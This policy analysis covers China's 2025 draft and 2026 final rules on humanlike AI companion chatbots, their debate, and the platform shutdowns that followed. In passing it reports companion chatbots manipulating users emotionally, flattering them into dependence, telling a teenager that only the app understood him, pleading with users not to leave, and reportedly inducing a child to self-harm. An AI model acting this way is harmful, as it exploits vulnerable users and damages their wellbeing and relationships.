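# China's December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI companion services

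## What the draft required and why China wrote it

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The most familiar examples are companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The draft Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services had 32 articles. In the accompanying notice (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), the CAC asked for public comments by 25 January 2026. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft interim measures*, the CAC and four other agencies issued a revised version on 10 April 2026, which has been in force since 15 July.

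### Why the CAC wrote it

Chinese regulators restricted young people's time online well before they regulated chatbots. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, give the main precedents: minors face substantial time limits on video games and may not use their phones during school, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also had a clause against addiction, but it was vague and was not enforced. In the 2025 draft, the CAC applied this set of tools to AI systems for the first time.

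The worry about AI in particular had entered official documents a few months earlier, in September 2025, when a leading Chinese standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an influential catalogue of AI risks. The risks it listed included "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" and the power of such products to influence what users do. China had not had a widely publicised death linked to a chatbot. Singer and Sheehan attribute the new entries to attention to foreign cases, above all the American lawsuit against the companion app Character.AI, a case Chinese policy circles often cite.

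Li Qiangzhi, deputy director of a policy institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, wrote an official commentary published alongside the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises it in English. Li argued that companion services collect users' most intimate thoughts, which can leak, and that their very human manner can make users so dependent that they withdraw from other people. Li also argued that vulnerable users may come to physical harm where age checks and content filters are weak.

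Yet Li also cited the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan, which calls for faster development of companion AI. 董 and 汪 (2026), of Xiamen University, point to an earlier precedent in the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. So the CAC was writing rules for an industry that the central government wants to grow, and parts of the draft seem to reflect that goal. Article 3 promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision, and Article 6 encouraged providers to use humanlike services for cultural communication and for keeping older people company.

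The most detailed figures on children come from a China Youth and Children Research Center survey run from June to August 2025. A team led by the researcher Sun Hongyan questioned 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and municipalities, including Beijing, Guangdong and Henan (Zou, 2026, *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*). *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (人民日报, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, reports that 61.7% of the pupils had used AI, and that the share was higher in primary school (60.0%) than in junior secondary school (56.1%). Homework was the most common use, at 71.0%, while 35.2% chatted with AI or confided in it. When troubled, 46.4% of the pupils who used AI said they would turn to it rather than to people around them, and 21.5% chose the answer that they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.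 That last share was above 24% among primary pupils, according to *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (李, 2026), a report in China Youth Daily.

It is unclear whether the 21.5% is a share of all pupils or only of those who use AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents it as a share of all the minors surveyed, but if Sun's team put the question only to AI users, it comes to about 13% of all pupils. The 46.4% probably reflects inclination more than habit, because more pupils said they would confide in AI when troubled than listed chatting or confiding among the things they do with it. Pupils on bad terms with their teachers were much more likely to want to talk only to AI (51.2%, nearly 30 points above pupils on good terms), but pupils were surveyed only once, so the data cannot show whether the bad relationships or the preference for AI came first.

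Zou called the survey "recently released" in April 2026, four months after the draft, so there is no sign that it shaped the text. It is useful as a measure of the problem the CAC had taken on. That problem is large, since by December 2025 China had 602 million users of generative AI, and people aged 19 or under were the biggest age group among them, at 26.4%.

### Which services fell under the rules

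Under Article 2, the draft applied to products and services that serve the public in China, use AI to simulate human personality traits, patterns of thinking and communication styles, and interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio or video. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) point out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that nothing in the article limited it to Chinese companies. On its wording, it could therefore reach a foreign firm with a companion app for users in China. On Geopolitechs' reading, the draft excluded companies' in-house tools, products for users abroad, speech-to-text software and image generators.

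The draft does not define "emotional interaction", which makes it hard to tell which products the rules cover. A virtual boyfriend clearly qualifies. Geopolitechs thought that whether a language tutor qualifies would depend on the product's purpose and how deep its relationship with the user goes. Singer and Sheehan noted that the wording could cover nearly every public chatbot, since most will interact emotionally if prompted.

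Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, proposed a test for emotional interaction. A dialogue would count if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". The test is partly circular because Article 11 of the draft obliged providers to assess users' emotions and respond to what they found. An ordinary chatbot whose maker followed Article 11 as a precaution could therefore meet two of Hong's conditions.

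Articles 12 and 18 added duties for "emotional companionship services", a term the draft also did not define. It seems to mean only companion chatbots, which suggests that the CAC intended the wider category to include other services.

### Conduct, design and training data

Article 7 listed prohibitions for both providers and users. Much of it repeated familiar limits on Chinese online content, such as bans on threats to national security, illegal religious activity, obscenity, gambling and defamation. The newer items concerned what a humanlike system can do to the person talking to it. Providers could not make false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour, or offer services that damage people's relationships with each other. They could not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide or self-harm, or injure a user's dignity and mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation.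 The article also banned leading users into unreasonable decisions through manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps". Because these products sell warmth, the lack of any test for telling ordinary warmth from emotional manipulation is a real gap in the article.

Article 9 covered product design. It required providers to build in protection for mental health, guidance on emotional boundaries and warnings of dependence, and it barred them from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction. *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (邹 and 刘, 2026) describes a case from the spring of 2026 that illustrates the behaviour at issue. A 16-year-old was awake at two in the morning while a chat app produced messages claiming that only it understood him and urging him to talk to it instead of his classmates. But a design goal is hard to prove,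 because a company that tunes its chatbot to keep people talking, and ends up with dependent users, can say it never aimed to make them dependent. Article 11 closed part of that gap because its duties depended on the user's state, whatever the company had intended.

Article 10 required providers to train their models on datasets that conform to socialist core values, the party's official set of civic and political ideals, and that reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Providers also had to clean and label their data, guard against poisoning (planted material meant to corrupt a model), check synthetic data for safety and keep their sources lawful and traceable. To make outputs safer, they had to use methods such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them.

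It is unclear how a company would prove that a dataset conforms to socialist core values. The 2023 generative AI rules set a similar requirement for models' outputs, and companies learned how to show compliance several months later, when TC260 specified how to test training data and outputs for illegal content.

### What a provider had to do when a user was in distress

Article 11 made the heaviest operational demands in the draft, and these increased with the danger to the user. Every provider had to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy. If it found extreme emotions or addiction, it had to take "necessary measures" to intervene. The draft left those measures mostly unspecified, but Article 16 required one of them, a pop-up reminding a dependent user that the replies come from an AI.

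More specific duties applied when a provider detected a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property. The provider had to prepare reply templates and promptly send a message that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and offered ways to reach professional support. With templates, people write the most sensitive messages in advance instead of leaving the model to generate them.

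If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers had to ask for these contact details when minors and older people registered. The draft did not require this for other adults, so a provider had no evident way to know whom to call about a 30-year-old. The article also did not say how quickly the person had to step in or what training they should have. Because the trigger was an explicit statement, a user who only hinted at suicide would have received a prepared message and a pointer to professional help.

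Every other requirement in Article 11 depends on the provider first assessing users' emotions and dependence. Providers can do this only by analysing what people type or say and how long they use the service, and the draft required it for every user of every service in scope. The draft offered no method for making these assessments while protecting privacy.

Article 23 could conflict with these duties. If a provider found that a user presented a "major safety hazard", it had to restrict, suspend or end that user's service, keep the records and report to the authorities. It is unclear from the text whether someone at risk of suicide would count. If so, a user who had been handed over to a human operator under Article 11 could have lost the service altogether.

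### Minors, older people and users in general

Article 12 required a minor mode, a restricted version of the service with settings for periodic reminders of reality and time limits, though the draft did not specify a number of hours. The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors only with a guardian's explicit consent. Guardians would get real-time alerts about safety risks and a summary of how the child used the service, and they could block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. Providers also had to be able to identify minors, switch suspected minors into minor mode, and offer a way to appeal.

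The guardian controls work only if a parent uses them. 李 reports that 67.9% of families in Sun's survey had no rules for AI use, so the automatic switch seems the more important safeguard, provided that companies can tell a child from an adult.

Article 13 required providers to guide older users towards naming an emergency contact, which was inconsistent with Article 11, where the contact was compulsory at registration. If an older user's life, health or property came into danger, the provider had to notify the contact and offer psychological or emergency help. Providers could not offer a service that imitated an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. A widow could therefore have an AI companion, which Article 6 encouraged, but not one that imitated her son. The drafters gave no reason for this ban, but the mention of property in the same article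 suggests that they were partly worried about fraud.

Articles 14 and 15 covered interaction data, meaning what a user and the service exchange. Users could delete their chat histories, and guardians could ask a provider to delete a minor's. Providers could not train models on interaction data or sensitive personal information unless the user gave separate consent. Nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China instead train on user data by default and let people opt out, according to Geopolitechs. Geopolitechs expected the new rule to make such data almost impossible for companies to obtain, and Singer and Sheehan judged the rule the most burdensome of the draft's operating requirements.

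The remaining safeguards applied to users of all ages. Article 16 required providers to state prominently that the user was dealing with an AI and not a natural person, and to repeat this in a pop-up at first use, at each new login and whenever they detected signs of excessive dependence. Article 17 required another pop-up after two hours of continuous use, suggesting a break. Users could close it and carry on, whereas the limits on minors' gaming restrict the playing time itself.

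Article 18 required emotional companionship services to give users an easy way to exit. When a user asked to leave, by button or keyword, the service had to stop promptly, and the provider could not obstruct the exit. A chatbot that answered "goodbye" with a plea to stay would arguably have broken that rule. Article 19 required providers that took a humanlike function offline to handle it properly, for instance by telling users in advance.

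### Enforcement

The CAC meant to supervise providers largely through their own reports. Article 21 required providers to carry out or commission a security assessment and file it with the provincial internet regulator. They had to do this when they launched a humanlike interactive service, added such functions to an existing product, changed the service substantially with new technology, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Small companies were therefore not exempt, and services that grew past a user threshold had to be assessed again.

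Article 22 required the assessment to cover the number and ages of users, how long they used the service, how the provider identified high-risk users, what happened when humans took over conversations, and how the provider handled complaints. Provincial regulators would review the reports every year and could inspect a company on site if they thought it necessary (Article 26). If the rule had taken effect in this form, regulators would have held figures on dependence and suicidal crises that companies otherwise keep to themselves.

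Article 24 required app stores to verify the security assessments and regulatory filings of humanlike apps, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove those that broke the rules. This would have mattered most for the many small products. When 邹 and 刘 searched a phone's app store for "AI companionship", they found more than a hundred apps, some with a dozen or so downloads and others with several hundred thousand, carrying age labels from 4 to 18. Provincial regulators could hardly visit all their makers, but an app store has to approve each app before anyone can download it.

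The draft's own penalties were light. China has no general AI statute, as 贾 and 龙 note, so the CAC had to base the draft on existing legislation such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 29 likewise relied on existing laws and administrative regulations to punish violations where these set a penalty. Where they did not, the authorities could warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refused, or the case was serious, they could order it to suspend the service. The draft had no fines of its own, so a company that skipped the two-hour reminder or had nobody available to take over a conversation would have risked a warning first and, if it persisted, the suspension of its product.

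## Arguments over the draft and how the final text settled them

Few of the lawyers, policy researchers and academics who commented on the draft doubted that companion chatbots can do harm. But they disagreed about how much the state should control the design of these products and whether companies could meet all of the CAC's proposed requirements.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the draft start from how companion services make money. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) points out that developers tune conversational systems to keep users, so a company's metrics count a three-hour session at two in the morning as a success. Users of the Chinese character-chat app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*.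 If the company sells attachment, a notice that the companion is a machine will probably change little, and the law has to regulate how the product behaves. Sofi therefore welcomed the two-hour reminder, which needs only a timer and no reading of messages.

Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of a research centre at Fudan University, presents the psychological side of the argument in an interview, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Xin argues that a chatbot answers at any hour and without the friction of a human relationship, so people confide in it more and more, and the system learns where they are vulnerable. Xin fears that users end up in "emotional solipsism", with nobody to correct what they feel.

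Dong (董) and Wang (汪) attribute this to a product feature they describe as catering to the user, in which the system learns which replies please someone and produces more of them. They cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic AI made people more dependent and reduced their prosocial intentions. They also cite a June 2025 report in Chinese state media that the chat app Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

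Critics in law and industry accepted the draft's aim but objected to how it would be carried out. 贾 and 龙 expected costs to rise because regulators could punish a provider for its model's output. They noted that a company might even have to judge whether a colour or object in an image carried a forbidden meaning. Zhao Wenya, a Beijing lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the safety duties were "very strict" and would need algorithms far better at reading human cues.

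A third view is that adults may choose such relationships for themselves. In the article *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin attributes this view to American law without endorsing it: users decide how far an artificial relationship goes and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Supporters of the draft reply that a product tuned to create attachment has already interfered with the choice. But this does not answer the privacy complaint. To protect people from dependence, the draft required companies to assess every user's emotions, which is most intrusive for those who have been most open. Sofi, who supported much of the draft, also worried about surveillance and preferred a duty that begins only when a user's words suggest a crisis.

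### The revised text

The CAC issued the final measures jointly with the four agencies responsible for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation. Several changes from the draft match public objections, but it is unclear whether those objections caused them.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction | "Sustained" emotional interaction only (Art. 2) |
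| Pleasing users | No specific ban | Ban on excessive pleasing that breeds dependence and damages real relationships (Art. 8) |
| Details at registration | Guardian or emergency contact for minors and older people | Age, and guardian or emergency contact, for every user (Art. 12) |
| Suicide or self-harm | Human takeover, plus a call to the contact | Assistance, plus a call to the contact (Art. 13) |
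| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners under 18; parental consent for other services under 14 (Art. 14) |
| Older users | No imitation of relatives | Guidance and risk warnings (Art. 15) |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 where life or health is harmed (Art. 30) |

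The ban on excessively pleasing users comes closest to what the supporters wanted. The draft banned addiction only as a design goal, but Article 8 prohibits the conduct itself, whatever the company intended. However, the article's wording seems to require a regulator to prove all three elements: that the service pleased the user too much, induced dependence or addiction, and damaged the user's real relationships. The last will be difficult to show from chat logs.

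Article 10 of the final text refers to service goals instead of the draft's design goals, and it requires companies to deploy safety measures together with a product's functions rather than design the two together. The final text also softens the two-hour reminder, which now recurs every two hours and asks users to watch their time instead of asking them to pause. Article 18 applies this reminder to all users, although the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to those who show signs of dependence. The final text drops the pop-ups at first use and at each login, but providers must still make clear that the user is dealing with an AI.

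### Which chatbots count

The draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot. Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC wanted this, because the limits on training data would then have hurt the whole Chinese AI industry. They thought the CAC might regulate a type of behaviour instead of a type of product, so the rules would apply to a chatbot while it was consoling someone but not while it was fixing code.

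Hong Yanqing tried to draw that line with a test under which a service counts if it meets two of three conditions: it recognises emotions, that recognition affects its replies, and its style is empathetic. The test gives some odd results. A language tutor that notices frustration and slows down would count, however dry its manner, because it recognises an emotion and acts on it. A companion that sounds tender but runs no emotion recognition would not count, since it meets only the style condition. It is also hard to say when recognition is "active" in a language model that responds to the tone of a message but has no separate component for recognising emotion.

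The final measures narrow the scope more simply, by adding the word "sustained". Article 2 lists emotional care, companionship and support as examples of what it covers. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where these do not involve sustained emotional interaction. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王, 洪 and colleagues, 2026) treats "sustained" as the decisive word because it excludes a single exchange with a customer-service bot but still covers long-term companionship.

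The exemption is weaker than it looks because it depends on the same undefined term as the rule. A homework helper that a pupil confides in every night could still count as a humanlike interactive service. General-purpose chatbots are not on the list of exempt tools, and the article doesn't say how many days or conversations make an interaction sustained. A company still has to guess whether the rule covers a chatbot that mostly answers questions but that some people use as a friend.

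Dong and Wang make a similar criticism but would ask whether a main function or feature of the service is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. The signs would be repeated exchanges with the same person, replies shaped by that person's history, comfort that goes beyond the task, and a purpose other than getting something done. They would list typical cases, such as AI pets, virtual idols and non-medical emotional counselling, and exclude game characters that keep to the game. Companies could apply this test more easily than Hong's, without having to take their models apart. But a general chatbot in which millions of people confide might fall outside it, since its maker could say that companionship is only a side effect.

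A technical standard could settle some of this. By February 2026, TC260, the committee on which Hong sits, had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the rules, and Singer and Sheehan expected the meaning of emotional interaction to be one of its main questions. On 17 June, the committee published five other draft standards for comment until 16 August. According to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026), they included security guidelines for AI involving minors, but none was about emotional interaction. It is unclear how far that standard has progressed. China timed its rules on labelling AI-generated content better, with the regulation and its technical standard taking effect on the same day in September 2025.

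Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules apply to services offered from abroad. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft could apply to them. Latham & Watkins considers this unlikely under the final measures because, unlike the 2023 generative AI rules, they do not expressly mention foreign providers. The revision did not settle the question because it hardly changed the relevant wording.

### When a user is in danger

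The draft's requirement that a human take over conversations in a crisis drew the most pointed objection. Singer and Sheehan report that Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The user would learn, at the moment of greatest distress, that someone else can read what they have written.

Handing over conversations also posed a practical problem. Xingye had 4.6 million monthly active users in December 2025, according to Sixth Tone. If only one in a thousand of them mentioned suicide in a month, the company would have had to hand over about 4,600 conversations, many of them at night. Some would have been false alarms, because software can mistake phrases such as "I'm dying of embarrassment", Sofi's example, for real distress.

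Sofi nevertheless defended the requirement, arguing that a company that offers emotional closeness to millions should employ people to deal with the consequences. In Sofi's view, an automatic message with a hotline number is a weak substitute because filters can miss some expressions of distress, and a chatbot that has agreed with someone for hours is badly placed to challenge distorted thinking and steer the person firmly away from harm, as a crisis counsellor would. These are good reasons to make human help available, but they do not show that a person should take over unasked. A service could offer a human counsellor and let the user decide whether to accept, which would avoid most of what worried Daum.

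Under Article 13 of the final measures, a provider that notices extreme emotional swings must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or another threat to life or health, the provider must intervene with assistance or other necessary measures and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same applies when a user has suffered or is facing a major loss of property. Human takeover and prepared reply templates are no longer compulsory, but a company may still use both.

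Part of Daum's objection also applies to contacting a parent. A teenager whose distress comes from problems at home may dread a message to a parent more than a stranger joining the chat, and Article 13 makes no exception for such cases.

Article 12 closes the draft's gap for most adults by requiring providers to ask every user for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. The drawback is that an adult who wants to use a companion privately must first name someone who may later hear about it.

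The final text only partly answers the critics' privacy objection to monitoring. Providers no longer have a general duty to assess each user's emotions and dependence. They must instead identify safety risks to users while protecting their privacy. But they still have to act when they notice extreme emotions or signs of dependence, and they can hardly notice either without analysing conversations.

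The revision also removes the risk that a user in crisis would be treated as a "major safety hazard" and cut off from the service. Article 24 now concerns major risks in the service itself and no longer includes a duty to report.

### Consent for training data

The commercial objection to the draft's consent rule for training data was that few customers would be likely to opt in. Singer and Sheehan had called the rule a prime candidate for softening or removal. Sofi answered that people confide in chatbots, so the records deserve protection comparable to that of health records.

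Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, that category includes information about health, religious belief and financial accounts, and all personal information of children under 14. A company therefore needs separate consent to train on a user's account of their depression, but not on small talk about football. 段 and colleagues describe the consent rule more broadly than the article's wording, as covering training data from humanlike services in general.

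The concession may be smaller than it seems for companion chatbots. Intimate conversations mix sensitive and trivial details, often in the same sentence, and a company has to separate them before training. It could have software scan every message, which is also intrusive, or ask for consent to train on everything, as the draft would have required. The change probably helps makers of general chatbots most, when the rules cover their products.

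### Minors and older people

The draft would have let a child of any age have an AI companion if a guardian agreed. The final measures ban services offering virtual relatives, partners and other "intimate relationships" for everyone under 18, even if a guardian agrees. A CAC official cited concern about minors' mental well-being, according to the state broadcaster CGTN.

The final rules are looser than the draft for some teenagers. Humanlike services other than virtual partners now require parental consent only for users under 14, so a 15-year-old may talk to a virtual study partner without consent but may not have a virtual girlfriend even if a parent agrees. It is unclear whether a virtual best friend counts as an "intimate relationship". That may matter more than the ban on partners, since many children use AI to confide rather than to flirt. Companies could also present much the same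 character as a friend instead of a partner.

The revision also dropped a guardian's right to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a 16-year-old who had confided in a virtual companion for years could lose the whole record because a parent sent an email. Guardians keep most of the other controls the draft gave them.

The final text dropped the ban on imitating older users' relatives, so the measures don't stop a widow from talking to an imitation of her son. This respects her choice but removes a clear barrier to a kind of deception that can cost people their savings. Under Article 15, providers should guide older users towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks and respond to their requests for help. The duty to call a contact when someone faces a major loss also offers some protection, but only if the provider notices in time.

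Draft rules on digital virtual humans, meaning AI characters with a visible human form, may also restrict such imitations. The CAC published them in April 2026. As 段 and colleagues explain, they would set rules for imitating the dead and require a company to get a person's separate consent before using their sensitive personal information to model them. Under that consent requirement, the son would decide rather than the widow.

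### Fines

Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 keeps the draft's warnings, public criticism and correction orders, and also lets regulators make a company suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, regulators order it to stop the service and may now also fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). If a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

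These sums are very small for a large company. MiniMax, the maker of Xingye, earned more than $18.7 million from that app and Talkie in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sixth Tone. At that rate, the maximum fine is less than half a day's revenue from the two apps. Such a company should worry more about an order to close the service or stop signing up users, and the draft already provided for suspension.

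### Faults that scholars still find

董 and 汪 criticise the final measures for not distinguishing companies that run companion services from those that supply the underlying models. The draft loosely defined a provider as any organisation or individual offering humanlike services. The final version does not define the term, although its duties on training data seem to concern model developers also. A developer that sells access to a general model may not know that a customer has built a virtual boyfriend with it. 董 and 汪 would hold such a developer responsible for harm only if it knew or should have known of the use and failed to take reasonable steps. The company running the service would have heavier duties, because it designs the character and profits from the user's attachment.

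They also object that the measures identify vulnerable people by age alone. An adult with a serious mental illness or an intellectual disability gets no special protection, although legal capacity under China's Civil Code depends on mental condition as well as age. 董 and 汪 propose a risk assessment before a user can open highly immersive features, modelled on the checks that financial firms make before they sell risky investments. It would combine questionnaires, behaviour and any medical evidence the user chose to provide, and users could ask a person to review the result.

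The proposed assessment would reach people whom the current rules miss, but it would also require chat companies to judge their customers' mental health, the intrusion that critics of the draft feared. 董 and 汪 would forbid using the results for advertising profiles or pricing. They are less clear about whether a vulnerable adult could be refused. They say that the assessment should not normally exclude anyone, but their proposed clause would require a designated contact's consent before a person with a mental illness could use a companion.

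## What happened after the rules took effect

Around 15 July 2026, three of China's largest technology companies removed user-created agents from their main chatbots. These are characters that people set up inside a chatbot app, each with its own name, personality and often voice. People had created tutors, assistants, friends, lovers and imitations of dead relatives. The main apps made for companionship stayed open, with new restrictions on minors.

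### The withdrawals

Tencent closed the agent feature of its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that their agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the final measures took effect. Alibaba made a similar announcement for Qwen on 4 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba set a shutdown date of 10 July for humanlike and user-created agents and 15 July for the remaining agent functions.

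The companies also differed in how they handled chat histories. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiled their arrangements from company notices and press reports.

| Chatbot | Agents closed | Notice given | Chat histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Unclear | Not shown after closure; Tencent advised users to copy them first |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | 12 days | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
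| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10 and 15 July | 6 and 11 days | No access after closure; Alibaba advised users to copy or export them first |

The final measures protect users' right to copy their interaction data. Alibaba let users copy theirs only before the agents closed, which happened on the day the measures took effect. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the rule.

Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, a companion app also owned by ByteDance. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the three months to October as a grace period for moving data to Maoxiang. However, according to Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), the notice only offered users the options of saving their old records and creating a new agent in Maoxiang.

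The loss was severe for some users. *“擦边”，一夜终结* (China News Weekly, 2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She had cloned his voice in an agent and entered his personality, his family history and their shared memories. She received the closure notice four days after she finished, and told the magazine it felt like losing him again. Another user, who had confided in an agent for about a year and a half, cried when she saw the pop-up notice. A third complained that the companies had removed everything without separating adults from minors or harmful content from good.

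### Why the companies closed the agents

ByteDance's notice cited only "product function adjustments". Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, gave a fuller explanation in *拟人化互动服务之变* (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026). Agents that look things up or draft documents fall outside the rules, but one that also remembers a user's feelings can gradually become a companion. Zhang said the platforms host too many agents to check each one for such features, so they closed the whole function to be safe.

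Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, similarly linked the closures to agents' long-term memory and role settings, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*). But these features also make an agent useful as a tutor or assistant, so a company can't simply delete them and keep the rest.

Others emphasise cost. Tian Feng, who runs a technology research institute, noted that Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds for a security assessment, and concluded that a large platform would face unlimited liability for reviewing millions of user-created agents. This conclusion goes further than the filing duty, which doesn't make a company liable for every character. Industry insiders told China News Weekly that agents were a minor feature with relatively few users, and that large companies saw little point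 in paying more to keep them compliant.

Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao offer much the same kind of character under the same rules and continued to operate, so the rules did not force these closures. ByteDance kept one product open while it closed the feature in another. Zhu Keli, an economist who spoke to Beijing News, called this risk isolation. A company can build age checks and content review more easily for a separate companion app than for a general-purpose chatbot.

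The three competitors' closures came within about two weeks of each other and were probably related, but the timing alone does not prove that the rules caused them. According to Stanciuc, Alibaba specifically mentioned "humanlike interactive agents" in its notice, the category that the CAC had just begun to regulate. The most likely explanation is that the rules made a minor feature a legal risk, and the companies decided it was not worth keeping.

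The rules' vague wording probably made that decision easier. Zhang considers the threshold for intervention the hardest part to apply, because the rules set no measurable standard for when a service has induced addiction or when a user's emotions require a response. Liu Wei, who directs a human–computer interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told China News Weekly that attachment forms over many conversations, so checking a single exchange may miss it. Liu suggested looking for signs such as a chatbot disparaging the user's real relationships or agreeing with every negative thought. These signs are sensible, but a platform would have to look for them across millions of private conversations.

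### What users did

Yuan and colleagues studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network with around 400 million monthly users. They combined terms about the closures with terms about AI companionship to make 55 search queries, which returned 4,035 usable posts with images from 10 April to 10 August 2026. A language model selected 1,556 of these as relevant. Its choices matched the researchers' own labels for 94.5% of the 200 posts they checked.

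The researchers drew a random sample of 120 relevant posts, with quotas to ensure a range of dates, lengths and levels of discussion. By the time they collected the full threads, 31 of the posts were no longer public. They read the remaining 89 posts, with their 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and coded them by theme.

Many users tried to save their companions by exporting chat histories, copying character descriptions and keeping voice recordings and pictures. Some then moved this material to another app, often after asking the companion to summarise its personality and their shared past. Others connected to a model directly through a developer interface or tried to run one on their own computer, but these options required money and skill. One person advised to rebuild a companion at home replied that they did not have a computer. Volunteers wrote export tools and tutorials and sorted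 strangers' records.

Even with a complete record, users often could not recreate their companion in a new app. Some apps stored the imported history but did not use it in conversation, so the companion seemed unaware of the past or referred to events that had never happened. A different underlying model could also produce an unfamiliar tone from the same character description. Some apps lacked features the old one had, such as letting the companion send the first message. One user described the companion's changed manner after a move as losing a lover for a second time.

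Some users judged that their moves had succeeded. One found that the companion still conversed naturally and recalled details of earlier chats, and another felt that theirs had returned once the character, model and memories were in place. The results therefore depended partly on the technology and partly on what each person had valued in the relationship. A companion moved to a second company's app can still disappear if that company changes its policy.

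This fits the earlier research that Yuan and colleagues review on Replika, an American companion app. In February 2023, Replika removed romantic and intimate features after action by the Italian data protection authority. Users kept their accounts and companions, but some concluded that their companion was no longer the same being, and they grieved. In China, many users lost the contents of their accounts as well as the character's behaviour.

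Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the regulators and compared the platforms to students who had too little time to finish an exam. Others suspected that ByteDance wanted to move people from Doubao to a product that earns more, and they cited Maoxiang's survival as evidence. A commenter replied that Doubao and Maoxiang were not comparable, because Maoxiang had different safeguards and was built for role-play.

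Some Doubao users urged others to boycott Maoxiang and leave it bad reviews. Maoxiang users objected that this would punish people who were just as attached to their own companions. A few posters called users who had moved to Maoxiang traitors, while others rejected the insult or apologised for it. Users also complained to customer service, consumer bodies and regulators.

Relatively few of the proposals Yuan and colleagues describe amounted to rejecting regulation altogether. Users asked for longer notice, full exports and read-only access to old chats, and some would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees to keep a companion. Several also supported stronger protection for minors. Their main complaint was that companies had responded to risks for some users by removing the service for all.

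The study cannot show how common any of these reactions were. People who post about losing a companion may be more distressed, or more technically skilled, than those who don't, and some commenters may never have had one. Posts from after the closures were also more likely to have disappeared (14 of the 34 the researchers selected, compared with 10 of the 56 from before). Data collection ended two months before Doubao's October deadline. The researchers treat users' theories about ByteDance's motives only as evidence of what users believed.

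### How far the apps complied

The best evidence on compliance comes from journalists who used the apps before and after the rules took effect. In late April and early May, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps, including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji. Users could skip youth mode with one tap, labels for AI content were unclear, and many built-in characters were sexually suggestive. Some apps charged users to unlock intimate storylines.

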